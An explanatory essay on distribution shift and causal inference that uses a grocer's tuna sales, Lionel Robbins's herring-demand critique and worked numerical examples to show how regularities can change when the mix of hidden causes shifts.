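# Do regularities learned from past data survive a change in the mix of unobserved causes?

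## What would it mean for a regularity to stay stable?

A statistical regularity is a relation estimated from data, such as the slope of a line linking a product's price to the quantity sold, or the share of patients with certain symptoms who turn out to have a disease. Businesses, hospitals and governments use such relations to predict new cases, and a machine learning model is a very flexible relation of the same sort. Anyone who predicts this way assumes that the relation found in the data will still hold next year or in the next town. The economist Lionel Robbins rejected that assumption in 1932 for the demand for herrings. Machine learning researchers now study the same problem under the name "distribution shift", which means any difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one in which people use the model.

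### A shop that predicts sales from price

Suppose a grocer records the price of canned tuna and the number of cans she sells each week. After 100 weeks, she works out average sales at each price. Price is an observed cause of sales because she records it. Sales also depend on the season, the weather, a rival's offers and what people nearby plan to cook, which are unobserved causes because she doesn't record them.

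The mechanism is a fixed function that determines sales from all of their causes, Y = f(X, U), where Y is sales, X is price and U is everything unobserved. Two weeks with the same price and the same unobserved causes would have the same sales. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, likewise write every variable in a system as a function of its direct causes and its own unobserved term. The grocer cannot see U, so she finds a range of sales figures at any one price. The regularity is the distribution of sales at each price, P(Y | X), or a summary of it such as an average or a slope. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses the same set-up for machine learning, with a distribution of outcomes at each input instead of a single correct answer, because hidden causes and noise are common in practice.

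An environment is a population, place, period or data source with its own distribution of data. The grocer's shop is one environment and a branch across town is another. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that uses household attributes to predict who receives food stamps. Each American state is a separate environment because each has its own eligibility rules. The mix of causes in an environment is the distribution of its unobserved causes, P(U). For the grocer, this includes the share of weeks that fall in Lent, the period before Easter when many Christians eat fish instead of meat, and the share of her customers who observe it.

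### Confounders and effect modifiers

Lent raises demand for tuna and also affects its price. Chevalier, Kashyap and Rossi (2000), in *Why Don't Prices Rise During Periods of Peak Demand?*, studied seven and a half years of data from a large Chicago supermarket chain and found that prices tend to fall when a product reaches its seasonal peak in demand. Nevo and Hatzitaskos (2005), in *Why Does the Average Price of Tuna Fall During Lent?*, used the same chain's records and found that much of the fall came from shoppers moving to cheaper brands. The average price paid for tuna dropped by 1.78 cents an ounce in Lent, but by only 0.51 cents when they held each product's weight in the average constant. Lent therefore lowers shelf prices, but by much less than the raw average suggests.

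A cause that influences both the input and the outcome, as Lent does here, is a confounder. If nobody has measured it, it is a hidden confounder. A measured variable that carries information about a hidden confounder is a proxy. For example, a grocer who forgot to record the season could partly infer it from her sales of hot cross buns.

The word "influences" matters in that definition because association is not enough. Statisticians traditionally asked only that a confounder be associated with the input and, at a given level of the input, with the outcome. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain that adjusting for some variables that meet this standard introduces bias where there was none. For example, a supplier's newsletter might run long when wholesale costs change, which also changes the grocer's price, and when there is a local festival, which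 also changes her sales. The newsletter's length is then associated with both price and sales but causes neither. If she compares only weeks with long newsletters, a week without cost news is probably a festival week, so the comparison creates a link between price and sales that did not exist before. VanderWeele and Shpitser tested six candidate definitions against two requirements, that adjusting for all the confounders should remove the bias and that adjusting for each one should help in some context. Only one definition met both. It counts a variable as a confounder if it belongs to some set of variables for which adjusting for the whole set removes the bias but adjusting for any smaller subset does not.

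An effect modifier is a cause that changes how strongly the outcome responds to another cause. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* calls effect modification "entirely different from confounding" and gives the example of an exposure that triples the rate of an illness in men but multiplies it by 1.5 in women. Sex may then modify the effect, whether or not men and women differ in how often they are exposed.

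One variable can play both parts, and Lent seems to. In Nevo and Hatzitaskos's demand model, the coefficient on price was −21.2 in ordinary weeks and changed by another −7.1 in Lent, so buyers were about a third more sensitive to price. When they used wholesale prices to correct for promotions missing from the data, the ordinary coefficient became −12.8 and the additional Lent effect became −20.6. Buyers were still more sensitive to price in Lent, but the size of the difference changed greatly, which is a reason to trust only its direction. Nevo and Hatzitaskos suggest that the extra demand in Lent may come from households with a different sensitivity to price, or from the same households using the tuna for different dishes, but they did not test one explanation against the other.

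Whether a variable modifies an effect can also depend on the scale. In an invented example, the grocer sells 100 cans in an ordinary week if the price is a dollar and 120 if it is 80 cents. In a week of Lent, the grocer sells 200 at a dollar and 220 at 80 cents. The price cut adds 20 cans in either season, but it raises sales by 20% in an ordinary week and by 10% in Lent, so Lent modifies the effect on a scale of ratios but not on a scale of differences. According to the glossary *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, when two variables both cause an outcome, each modifies the effect of the other on at least one of the two scales.

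### Seeing a price and setting a price

The grocer, like the Chicago chain, tends to cut her price in Lent. Her 100 weeks look like this:

| Price | Weeks in Lent | Ordinary weeks | Average sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 8 weeks at 220 cans | 12 weeks at 120 cans | 160 |
| 1 dollar | 2 weeks at 200 cans | 78 weeks at 100 cans | 102.5 |

Her supplier, who knows the price but not the date, wants to guess the week's sales. If he learns that the price is 80 cents, his best guess is 160 cans. The low price is evidence that it may be Lent, and he is right to use that evidence.

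Predicting what would happen if the grocer charged 80 cents every week is a different problem. Ten weeks in 100 would still fall in Lent, so she would sell an average of 0.1 × 220 + 0.9 × 120 = 130 cans a week. At a dollar every week, she would sell 110. The lower price would therefore raise sales by 20 cans a week, while the ledger shows a gap of 57.5 cans between weeks at 80 cents and weeks at a dollar.

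In standard notation, the supplier's quantity is E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among cases where the input happens to be x. The grocer's quantity is E[Y | do(X = x)], the average outcome if someone sets the input to x in every case. Setting the price replaces the mechanism that normally determines it and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) explains that the two quantities differ when X and Y have a common cause that nobody has controlled for.

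Observing that X has some value can tell us much more about Y than setting X to that value would. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives an example in which a hidden cause U equals 1 with probability p, and both X and Y copy U. Anyone who sees X = 1 can be certain that Y = 1, but setting X = 1 leaves the probability that Y = 1 at p, because X has no influence on Y. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) makes the same point with a barometer. A low reading is a good reason to expect rain, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause any.

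A confounder can bias an estimated relation in either direction. The grocer's habit of discounting in Lent makes price seem to affect sales more than it does. Hotel managers create the opposite bias by raising prices when they expect to be full. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, who studied 14 months of bookings from nine European hotels, note in *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* that researchers have often found a positive correlation between hotel prices and sales. Someone who took that correlation as causal would conclude that guests prefer to pay more.

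The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed the do-notation, thinks that economists neglect the distinction. In *Comments on Nick Huntington-Klein's review "Pearl before economists"*, Pearl (2023) distinguishes the demand to expect when the price is "reported to be" some value from the demand to expect when it is "controlled at" that value. His third question is what demand would have been at another price, given the current one. For the grocer's one-dollar weeks, the answer is 122.5 cans at 80 cents, which is lower than 130 because few of those weeks fell in Lent. Pearl says he put the three questions to well over a hundred econometrics students and faculty, who had no trouble with the first, while only one person solved the second and nobody solved the third. This was an informal poll by a party to the dispute, but it suggests that people with technical training easily confuse the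 questions.

For both kinds of prediction to stay reliable, a probability must persist: P(Y | X) for the supplier, which need not be causal, and P(Y | do(X)) for the grocer. Knowing the correct value of either in one shop is not enough to determine its value in another.

### Why the usual guarantees stop at the old distribution

Most machine learning begins with empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools all the data and chooses the prediction rule with the smallest average error. The justification is that the average error on many past cases is close to the average error to expect on new ones. Hoeffding's inequality makes this precise. If a rule is chosen in advance, its error on each case is scored between 0 and 1, and n cases are drawn independently from a distribution P, then the probability that its average error on those cases differs from its true average under P by more than t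 is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). For 1,000 cases and a margin of 0.05, that is about 1.3%. If one picks the rule because it did best on those same cases, the bound has to be looser, by an amount that depends on how many rules were considered.

The past cases are drawn from P, and the inequality bounds the error under P, so the bound applies to new cases only if they also come from P. Collecting more data narrows the gap between the sample and P, but not any gap between P and the distribution of the new cases. A grocer with a million weeks of records from one shop would know that shop extremely well but might still be wrong about another.

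To guarantee performance in a new environment, theorists have to account for how it differs from the old one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* takes the usual approach of bounding the error in the new environment by the error in the old one plus a measure of how far the two distributions differ. That measure depends on the new distribution, so nobody can calculate it from the old records alone.

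### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y factors in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y), and researchers classify shifts by which factor changes.

In a covariate shift the inputs change and the outcome given the inputs keeps its distribution:

P_old(X) ≠ P_new(X), while P_old(Y | X) = P_new(Y | X).

The branch across town might charge 80 cents more often but sell just as much as the first shop at that price. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Even a relation that holds perfectly is of limited help with inputs that never came up before. If the grocer has never charged 50 cents, her ledger has no entry for it. The overlap condition rules this out because it requires that every kind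 of case in the new environment also occurred in the old data.

In a label shift the outcomes become more or less frequent, and the inputs that go with each outcome keep their distribution:

P_old(Y) ≠ P_new(Y), while P_old(X | Y) = P_new(X | Y).

An epidemic is the usual example. Suppose 80% of people with an illness and 20% of people without it have a fever. If those rates hold while the share of the population that is ill rises from 10% to 50%, the share of people with a fever who have the illness rises from 31% to 80%. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls this kind of change "prior probability shift".

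In a concept shift the outcome given the observed inputs changes its distribution:

P_old(Y | X) ≠ P_new(Y | X).

The grocer would face a concept shift if the branch sold an average of 90 cans at 80 cents, where the first shop sold 160. Definitions vary. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which calls it concept drift, also requires P(X) to stay the same, as does *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*. Reddy and colleagues require only that P(Y | X) differ, and the term has that wider sense here. A label shift is then usually a concept shift too, as the fever example shows. A concept shift damages a predictor most directly, because the predictor estimates P(Y | X).

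### The question

A relation is invariant if it is the same in every environment under consideration. Subbaswamy and colleagues call a distribution P(Y | Z), for some set of inputs Z, stable if it is equal in any two environments that share the same causal structure. Econometricians use a related term, autonomy, for how far a relation survives changes elsewhere in the system.

Some failures of invariance have an obvious source. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care, which the data did not record. The original researchers wanted to use such a model to decide whom to admit, before anyone had received the care that kept the asthmatic patients alive. The admission policy, which is one of the mechanisms, differs between the two environments,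 so the relation between asthma and lower risk fails.

This time, every mechanism is the same in both of the grocer's shops. The second branch sets its prices by the same rule as the first, and its customers, given the same price, season and dinner plans, buy exactly as many cans as the first shop's customers would. What else must be true for the averages in her old ledger, 160 cans at 80 cents and 102.5 at a dollar, to hold in the new shop?

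## What did Robbins object to?

Lionel Robbins, a professor at the London School of Economics, would have told the grocer not to rely on her ledger. Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, argued that economists can deduce general laws from simple facts about scarcity and choice. For example, if people buy less of a good as it gets more expensive, a fall in supply must raise its price. But he thought economists could not attach permanent numbers to such laws, because the numbers depend on what people want and on the technology of the day. In his view, economic laws govern neither. He made this case in the fifth chapter, using the demand for herrings as his main example.

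### Blank's elasticity

Suppose a government orders fishmongers to sell herrings below the market price, and an official wants to forecast the shortage. He looks up the research of Blank, an economist Robbins invented. Blank found that the elasticity of demand for herrings in 1907–8 was 1.3, which means a price cut of 1% raised the quantity buyers wanted by about 1.3%. The official announces that demand will exceed supply by two million barrels.

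To get that figure, he would need to know the size of the market, the size of the price cut and how fishermen respond to it, as well as the elasticity. In a market of 10 million barrels, a cut of 10% would raise demand by about 1.3 million, so the other 0.7 million would have to come from smaller catches. Robbins ignores these complications, assumes that Blank measured correctly, and asks why a number that was right in 1907–8 should still be right when the official uses it.

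People need food, but other foods can replace herrings, so Robbins denied that anyone could derive the demand for herrings from bodily needs. He said that demand also depends on fashion, religious belief (which affects the grocer in Lent), the supply of other foods, the size and character of the population, the distribution of income and the amount of money in circulation. Better transport can bring in buyers from further away, and a discovery in cooking can make herrings more or less attractive.

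Robbins doubted that longer records would solve the problem. An economist could collect prices and sales over many years, correct them for the seasons and for population growth, and calculate an average elasticity. Robbins accepted that this average would describe the forces at work in those years, but he saw no reason to think that the same causes had operated throughout or would produce the next change. In a 1932 footnote, he named some real counterparts of Blank, including Henry Schultz and Wassily Leontief, who were estimating demand curves from market statistics. He dropped the footnote from the second edition.

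### An average of 166 business cycles

Robbins was much harsher about the American economist Wesley Mitchell, who studied business cycles, the swings between boom and slump. Mitchell had gathered the lengths of 166 cycles from different countries since the end of the eighteenth century. He averaged them and fitted a log-normal curve, a lopsided distribution in which the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve. Robbins asked what meaning this could have when the cycles came from such different times, places and business institutions. He thought the only reason to put them side by side was to contrast them. The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern had already made a similar criticism. By Robbins's account, Mitchell replied only that his Chinese observations came from coastal towns and that the spread of lengths around the average was of theoretical interest.

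Robbins generalized from this case, claiming that probability theory justifies averaging only if there is reason to believe that homogeneous causes are at work. This is wrong as a general rule. A life insurer averages over people who die of hundreds of different causes, and if it samples its policyholders at random, the sample average approaches the average for all of them. Hoeffding's inequality also holds when the cases are drawn from a mixture of very different kinds. The insurer's average becomes a bad guide if the mixture changes, for instance because the company starts advertising to mountaineers.

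The objection to Mitchell still holds in a narrower form. His 166 cycles were not a random sample from a larger population that would also include the next American cycle, so their average depends on how many cycles each country contributed. If cycles lasted four years in one country and eight in another, 100 cycles from the first and 66 from the second would average 5.6 years, which is typical of neither. If the second country's records had covered more cycles, the average would have been higher, even with no change in either economy.

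Robbins also judged the statistical approach by its results. About a century earlier, Richard Jones had called for economics to rely on observation instead of abstract deduction, in a lecture at King's College, London. Robbins wrote that since then neither the historical school in Germany nor the "institutionalists" in America had found a single lasting quantitative law, and that the slump of the 1930s had taken them by surprise. Short records and crude methods would also explain this failure, so it does not show that differing causes were to blame. The deductive economics Robbins favored also fell short by this standard. He thought that a few deductive theorists might completely explain depressions within the next few years, but economists still disagree about what caused the slump of the 1930s.

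### New proportions and new causes

A relation can be more stable because it has many unlike causes. If 10,000 households of similar size each buy more or less fish from week to week for unrelated reasons, most of the variation cancels out, and their total demand varies only a hundredth as much, in percentage terms, as one household's. For a town's demand to change much, many households must change in the same direction, or different households must move in. Most of the influences Robbins named can cause such changes, since a new religious doctrine, a redistribution of income or a railway affects thousands of buyers together. His examples therefore support his conclusion better than his general remark about heterogeneous causes does.

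They also include two kinds of change that he did not separate. A railway that brings herrings to an inland town adds customers whose tastes already existed, so the old causes now occur in new proportions. A new way of cooking herrings may introduce a cause that nobody has observed. Someone who had recorded how each kind of customer behaves could calculate the effect of the new proportions, but could not work out the effect of the new recipe from records made before it existed.

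Robbins never explicitly claimed that a regularity can disappear just because its causes occur in new proportions, with each cause keeping the same influence. He came closest when he called demand "a function of a great many apparently independent variables", which resembles the formula Y = f(X, U), with price as X and his list of influences as U. But he added "as it were" and never said that the function itself stays fixed, so his words also allow for the influence of each cause to change. Hoover (2002), in *Sutton's Critique of Econometrics*, describes Robbins's underlying fear as being that "unsystematic changes in relevant factors will generate predictive failure", which also leaves open whether each factor keeps the same influence. The argument about proportions is therefore a reconstruction. It is harder to answer than what Robbins wrote, because under it prediction can fail even if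 the mechanisms are perfectly stable.

### What Robbins conceded

Even in 1932, Robbins allowed that an estimated elasticity might give some guidance about the immediate future. In the second edition of the *Essay*, Robbins (1935) said that he had not fundamentally changed his mind, but he rewrote parts of the fifth chapter and softened several sentences.

| Subject | First edition, 1932 | Second edition, 1935 |
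|---|---|---|
| Status of an average elasticity | Not one of the "laws" | Not one of the "immutable laws" |
| Relation to the future | No presumption that it will describe the future | No presumption that it must continue to do so |
| Practical value | Important when made and perhaps for a short time after | "Very considerable" |
| Advice about herrings | None | Estimate the elasticity again from recent data |
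| Contrast with his own postulates | Not discussed | A difference of degree |

The change in the second row matters because it alters the claim. Saying there is no presumption that an elasticity will hold means that nobody has grounds to expect it to, whereas saying there is no presumption that it must hold only denies a guarantee. An economist can use an old estimate without claiming a guarantee.

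Robbins conceded more when he advised estimating again. He wrote that nobody who wanted to be helpful about herrings would rely on "the wretched Blank" when more recent data were available. But recent data are also about the past, and if the past gave no reason to expect anything of the future, last year's elasticity would be as useless as Blank's. The advice makes sense only if elasticities usually change slowly, in which case the important question is how slowly they change.

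An invented example shows why the speed of change matters. Suppose the true elasticity moves up or down each year by a random amount, typically 0.1, and that an estimate from one year of data is typically wrong by 0.3. If economists use only the latest year to predict the next, their typical error is about 0.32. If they average the last five years, it falls to 0.20, because the mistakes in the yearly estimates partly cancel. If they average 25 years, it rises again to 0.30, because the oldest years describe a market that has since changed. Even if Blank had measured the elasticity perfectly in 1908, his figure would typically be wrong by about 0.5 by 1935. If the elasticity changed more slowly, it would be best to average more years, and if it never changed, Blank's data would be as useful as recent data. Robbins gave no estimate of the speed, so the official cannot use his argument to decide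 which data are too old.

### A difference of degree

In the second edition, Robbins raised a good objection to his own view. His theory assumes that people can rank their aims by importance, and most of its familiar results also assume that people buy less of a good when its price rises. Both assumptions are only probable, so they seem no different in kind from the assumption that the elasticity of demand for herrings is 1.3. Robbins admitted that the difference is one of degree, but he thought it so large that economists may treat it as a difference in kind. He argued that people are overwhelmingly unlikely to have no ranking at all. An upward-sloping demand curve is less unlikely but should still be rare, whereas an elasticity will almost certainly change.

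This reply compares a vague statement with an exact one. The statement that people buy less when the price rises means only that the elasticity, as Blank measured it, is above zero, whereas almost any change would falsify the claim that it equals 1.3. It would be fairer to compare the vague statement with the claim that the elasticity lies between 1 and 1.6. That range is much more likely to hold next year than the exact figure, and the official could still use it, since it implies that a 10% price cut would raise demand by roughly 10% to 16%. A wider range would be safer still but less informative, and no particular width separates a historical fact from a law.

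Robbins also had no measurements of how often or how much elasticities change. His list of influences shows only that the demand for herrings could change. To measure the changes, someone would have to repeat Blank's work in other years and ports. Robbins therefore ranked statistical estimates far below his postulates based on a claim that only more statistical estimates could confirm.

The postulates are also less secure than Robbins suggested. Hausman (2023), in *Inexactness in Economic Theory*, points out that people's preferences are not always transitive. Someone may prefer tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, but cocoa to tea. In Hausman's view, no well-informed person believes otherwise. Robbins thought that economists know such premises by looking into their own minds. Hoover replies that this is also an inference from observation, with a very small sample, ourselves.

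Part of Robbins's reply is still plausible. The direction in which buyers respond to a price is likely to last longer than the exact size of their response. But this applies to the causal effect of price, and may not apply to the correlation between price and sales in past records. The positive correlation between hotel prices and sales, for instance, could reverse if managers began to set prices differently.

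Backhouse and Durlauf (2009) are harsher in *Robbins on economic generalizations and reality in the light of modern econometrics*. They conclude that his attitude to empirical work rested on indefensible assumptions, and that the role he gave such work undermined his belief in the primacy of theory. His own examples make the second charge easy to understand. Robbins blamed the failure of the Currency School, a group of nineteenth-century monetary theorists, on its neglect of bank credit, and he said that only the facts can tell an economist what currently counts as money. He also accepted that the simple theory of supply and demand could not explain booms and slumps, and that observation had revealed this, but he insisted that only theory could supply the solution. If observation determines where a theory applies and where it fails, it is hard to see why theory should always come first.

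Backhouse and Durlauf find the same attitude in calibration, a method they associate with the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. Economists who calibrate a model take many of its numbers from earlier studies or long-run averages, instead of estimating the whole model by its fit to the data. Like Robbins, they prefer theory to formal statistical tests, but they need the borrowed numbers to hold outside the data that produced them, which Robbins doubted.

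### Mill's tides and Keynes's test

A century before Robbins, the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill had also argued that economics cannot predict exactly. Hausman explains that Mill compared it to the science of tides. Scientists know the main causes of a tide, the pull of the sun and moon, but not all the minor ones, which include the details of the shore and seabed. Mill thought generalisations about people of a given age, profession or country were true of most of them at best. He wanted to derive them from deeper laws of human nature, because the derivation would also show where they stop being true. Robbins gave the official no such way to find the limits of Blank's result, and Mill's method provides one only if someone knows the deeper laws.

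Mill called economic laws "tendencies". In Hausman's account, a tendency is a cause whose contribution to the outcome stays the same when other causes are added, as the moon's pull does when the sun pulls too. The effect of pouring water over salt, by contrast, depends on which other chemicals are present. The grocer's price cut is like the moon's pull, because it adds the same number of cans in either season. In Chicago, shoppers' sensitivity to price seems to have changed in Lent, so the effect of price was more like that of the water. Mill could add up the separate effects of price and season in the grocer's shop, but in Chicago he would also have needed to know how the two combine. His tendencies supply a part of the sharper argument that Robbins left out, namely causes that keep the same influence in every combination.

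In 1939 John Maynard Keynes reviewed the work of Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist who had used regression equations to explain the ups and downs of investment. Keynes said that the method required an environment that stayed uniform over time in every relevant respect, apart from the factors in the equations. He suggested that Tinbergen divide his records into shorter periods and see whether each gave similar results. If they did, there would be some ground for projecting the results into the future, although conditions might still change.

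Keynes shared Robbins's worry but turned it into something an economist could check. If the elasticity of demand for herrings were about 1.3 in each of four decades, the official would have a better reason to use it than if it had jumped between 0.5 and 2. But each decade contains less data than the full records, so the estimates will differ somewhat by chance even if nothing has changed. And no way of dividing the records will reveal a cause that stayed constant throughout them.

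The Phillips curve, a relation in which inflation is lower when unemployment is higher, shows how serious the second weakness can be. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together, which forecasters had not expected. Hoover argues that some of the causes had previously varied too little for anyone to estimate their effect. If so, an economist who divided the records of the 1960s into shorter periods would have found no sign that the relation would fail.

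### Hoover's defence of local regularities

John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, returned to the old debate in *Marshall's Tendencies*, which asks how far simple mathematical models can represent an economy when many of the things that drive it are hard to quantify. He did not think economists had answered the early objections. *Flawed theories can cost billions*, Ormerod's review of the book, quotes Sutton's judgement that the problems were "deep and serious".

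Hoover finds two explanations of unstable relations in Sutton's book. The optimistic one is that relations shift because of unobserved factors that a fuller model would take into account. The pessimistic one, which Hoover calls Sutton's nightmare, is that large factors change in ways no probability distribution can describe, so even unlimited data would not help. The sharper version of Robbins's argument fits the optimistic explanation, because its mechanisms are fixed and someone who measured the missing causes could explain why the relation had changed. Robbins himself was closer to the pessimistic one, since he thought it very unlikely that economists would ever discover a law governing such changes.

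Hoover replies that universal laws are the wrong standard, even for the natural sciences. An engineer designing a steam engine has to learn how particular materials behave from experiments on them, because the general theory of engine efficiency is little help with that. Similarly, traders who use the Black–Scholes formula to price an option (a right to buy or sell a share at an agreed price) need a figure for how much the share price fluctuates. Theory doesn't supply it, so they estimate it from data and assume that it will hold while they use it. According to Hoover, many useful regularities are local in this way. People have to measure and keep updating them, but they are often stable enough to help.

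Hoover also distinguishes between predicting an event and predicting a relation. One theory of finance implies that nobody can forecast whether a share will rise or fall next week, so each failed forecast supports the theory. He defends the Phillips curve in a similar way. Its inventor, the economist A. W. Phillips, understood that a lasting rise in inflation would shift the curve, and later versions that include factors such as supply shocks are consistent with both the 1960s and the 1970s. This is good evidence that a stable relation existed, but it would not have helped a forecaster in 1969, who had no data to estimate the missing parts.

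Hoover's practical advice is close to what Robbins said about herrings in 1935, since both tell the economist to measure the relation locally and measure it again when conditions change. But Robbins thought of the result as economic history with some short-term uses, while Hoover sees no sharp break between a local regularity and a fundamental theory. Neither explains how the official could tell, before new data arrive, whether conditions have already changed too much for the old number to be useful.

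## How can a regularity change when no causal influence has?

The grocer's second shop uses the same pricing rule as the first, and its customers respond to price and season in the same way, but her old averages can still be wrong there. Suppose the shop opens in January and she checks its records after 30 weeks, six of them in Lent. Lent then makes up 20% of those weeks, compared with 10% in the old ledger.

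In the first shop, she charged 80 cents in 80% of the weeks in Lent and in about 13% of ordinary weeks. If she does the same in the new shop, she will charge 80 cents in about eight of the 30 weeks, and 60% of those will be in Lent, compared with 40% in the first shop. Average sales at 80 cents will be 0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 120 = 180 cans, up from 160 in the old ledger. Average sales at a dollar will rise only from 102.5 to about 105.5. The difference in average sales between the two prices will grow from 57.5 cans to about 74.5, although a price cut still adds exactly 20 cans in any week.

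### A weighted average whose weights can change

The same thing can happen with other outcomes and other hidden causes. To find how likely an outcome y is among cases with input x, divide those cases into groups by their unobserved causes u, find the probability of y in each group, and average the results, counting each group in proportion to its size:

P_e(y | x) = Σ_u P(y | x, u) P_e(u | x)

The subscript e marks whatever can differ between environments. P(y | x, u) has no subscript because it is the mechanism, which stays fixed. For the grocer, it is her sales at each price in each season. P_e(u | x) gives the weights, such as the share of 80-cent weeks that fall in Lent. The regularity is therefore a weighted average of fixed quantities, so it can change when only the weights do. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use this formula in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* to explain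 why a classifier that works on its training data can fail elsewhere.

Bayes's rule shows where the weights come from:

P_e(u | x) = P_e(x | u) P_e(u) / P_e(x)

A regularity can change because the mix of causes, P_e(u), has changed, as in the grocer's new shop, or because the input responds differently to those causes, which alters P_e(x | u). Yu and colleagues concentrate on the second case, in which the hidden causes may be exactly as common as before. In their example, a model learns to judge whether reviews are favourable from data in which most Amazon reviews are positive. It treats the source as a sign of approval, so it fails on new data in which most Amazon reviews are negative. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a similar problem with chest X-rays, whose text, colouring and orientation depend on the hospital department that took them. A model that has no record of the department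 may use these details to predict pneumonia, and its predictions become unreliable when a department changes its equipment.

In both examples, the mechanism that produces the input arguably changed. The argument about proportions keeps that mechanism fixed too and changes only the mix of hidden causes. Whether and how the slope changes then depends on how the hidden cause affects the outcome and the input.

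### A hidden cause that only adds to the outcome

Suppose the grocer had set her prices by tossing a weighted coin, so that prices were unrelated to the season. Lent would then make up 10% of the weeks at either price in the first shop, and average sales would be 130 cans at 80 cents and 110 at a dollar. In the new shop, where Lent makes up 20% of the weeks, the averages would be 140 and 120. Both are 10 cans higher, and the difference between them is still 20.

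In general, if Y = g(X) + U and U is independent of X, which means that knowing the input tells you nothing about U, then

E_e[Y | X = x] = g(x) + E_e[U]

The mix affects only the last term, which is the same at every x, so a change in the mix moves the line up or down without changing its slope. This is the mildest kind of failure, because the grocer has to estimate only one new number, and a few weeks of sales in the new shop would give her a rough idea of it.

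The spread of sales changes as well as the average. Since Lent adds 100 cans to a week's sales, the standard deviation of weekly sales at a given price is 30 cans when 10% of weeks are in Lent and 40 cans when 20% are. If she used her old records to decide how much spare stock to keep, she would run out more often, even after correcting the average.

The slope is guaranteed to survive a change in the mix only on a scale where the effects add up. Medical studies and many classifiers instead work with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 10% to 50% among severely ill patients and from 50% to 90% among mildly ill ones. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1 in the severe group and from 1 to 9 in the mild group, a factor of nine in both. If doctors give the drug at random in a hospital with equal numbers of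 both kinds of patient, recovery rises from 30% to 70%, and the odds rise by a factor of only 5.4. In a hospital with only severe cases, the factor would be nine. The odds ratios differ even though the drug works identically in both hospitals and nothing confounds the comparison, while the recovery rate rises by 40 percentage points in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reports a case by the epidemiologist Sander Greenland in which the odds ratio was the same in every group but half as large in the pooled data.

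### A hidden cause that changes the response

Blank's elasticity of 1.3 could have come from a town with two kinds of household. One kind eats fish every Friday for religious reasons and has an elasticity of 0.5. The other is just as happy with sausages and has an elasticity of 2.0. The elasticity of the whole market is the average of the two, weighted by the share of the herrings that each kind buys. If the Friday households buy 7 barrels out of every 15 and the sausage-eaters buy the other 8, it is

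(7/15) × 0.5 + (8/15) × 2.0 = 1.3

Then a factory closes, and most of the sausage-eaters leave town to look for work. Those who remain buy only 1.75 barrels, while the Friday households still buy 7. The shares are now 80% and 20%, and the market elasticity is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.8

Each household responds to prices as it did before. But a 1% price cut, which used to raise total spending on herrings by about 0.3% because people bought 1.3% more, now reduces it by about 0.2%. Fishmongers who trusted Blank and cut their prices to increase revenue would lose revenue instead.

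This example needs no link between the price and the kind of household. If Y = a + B(U)·X and U is independent of X, the fitted slope is E_e[B(U)], the average response in that environment, which changes when the mix of households changes. But the market elasticity in this town will lie between 0.5 and 2.0 for every mix of the two kinds of household, so an official who knew how each kind behaves would know this range without knowing the mix.

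The weights also depend on the price. If the price doubled in Blank's original market and each household kept its own elasticity, the sausage-eaters would cut their purchases from 8 barrels to 2, and the Friday households from 7 to about 5. The market elasticity would fall to about 0.93 without anyone moving away. The demand curve would be unchanged, since 1.3 described only one part of it. An official who finds a new elasticity therefore cannot conclude that the mix of households has changed until he has compared demand at the same prices.

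Philosophers have disagreed about whether an average like 1.3 describes a causal relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nancy Cartwright wanted to judge causes only against a background in which no other cause of the outcome varies. John Dupré argued for accepting average effects, which Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober had called a "sorry excuse for a causal concept". The encyclopedia entry supports Dupré's position, treating average effects as real facts about a population that differ between populations because the background causes differ. On this view, Blank discovered a real causal fact, but only about his town in 1907–8.

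### A hidden cause that also affects the input

A confounder can disrupt a regularity more, because the input then carries information about the hidden cause. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a treatment that doctors prescribe more often to severely ill patients, who are also less likely to recover. If the distribution of severity changes, the relation between treatment and recovery may change too, even if the treatment is just as effective as before.

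Here is a version with numbers. Let U be how severe a patient's illness is, N how readily the patient's doctor prescribes, X the dose and Y the patient's improvement. All four are differences from the average, so their means are zero. N is independent of U and has a variance of 1. Sicker patients get higher doses, and each unit of the drug adds one unit of improvement, while each unit of severity takes away three:

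X = U + N

Y = X − 3U

An analyst who has records of X and Y but not U fits a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X:

slope = 1 − 3 × Var(U) / (Var(U) + 1)

Two hospitals treat patients whose average severity is the same. Their doctors follow the same rule, and an extra unit of the drug gives every patient one extra unit of improvement. In the first hospital, the patients are about equally ill and Var(U) = 0.25, which gives a slope of 0.4. In the second, some patients are much sicker than others and Var(U) = 1, which gives a slope of −0.5. The drug therefore seems to help in the first hospital and to harm in the second.

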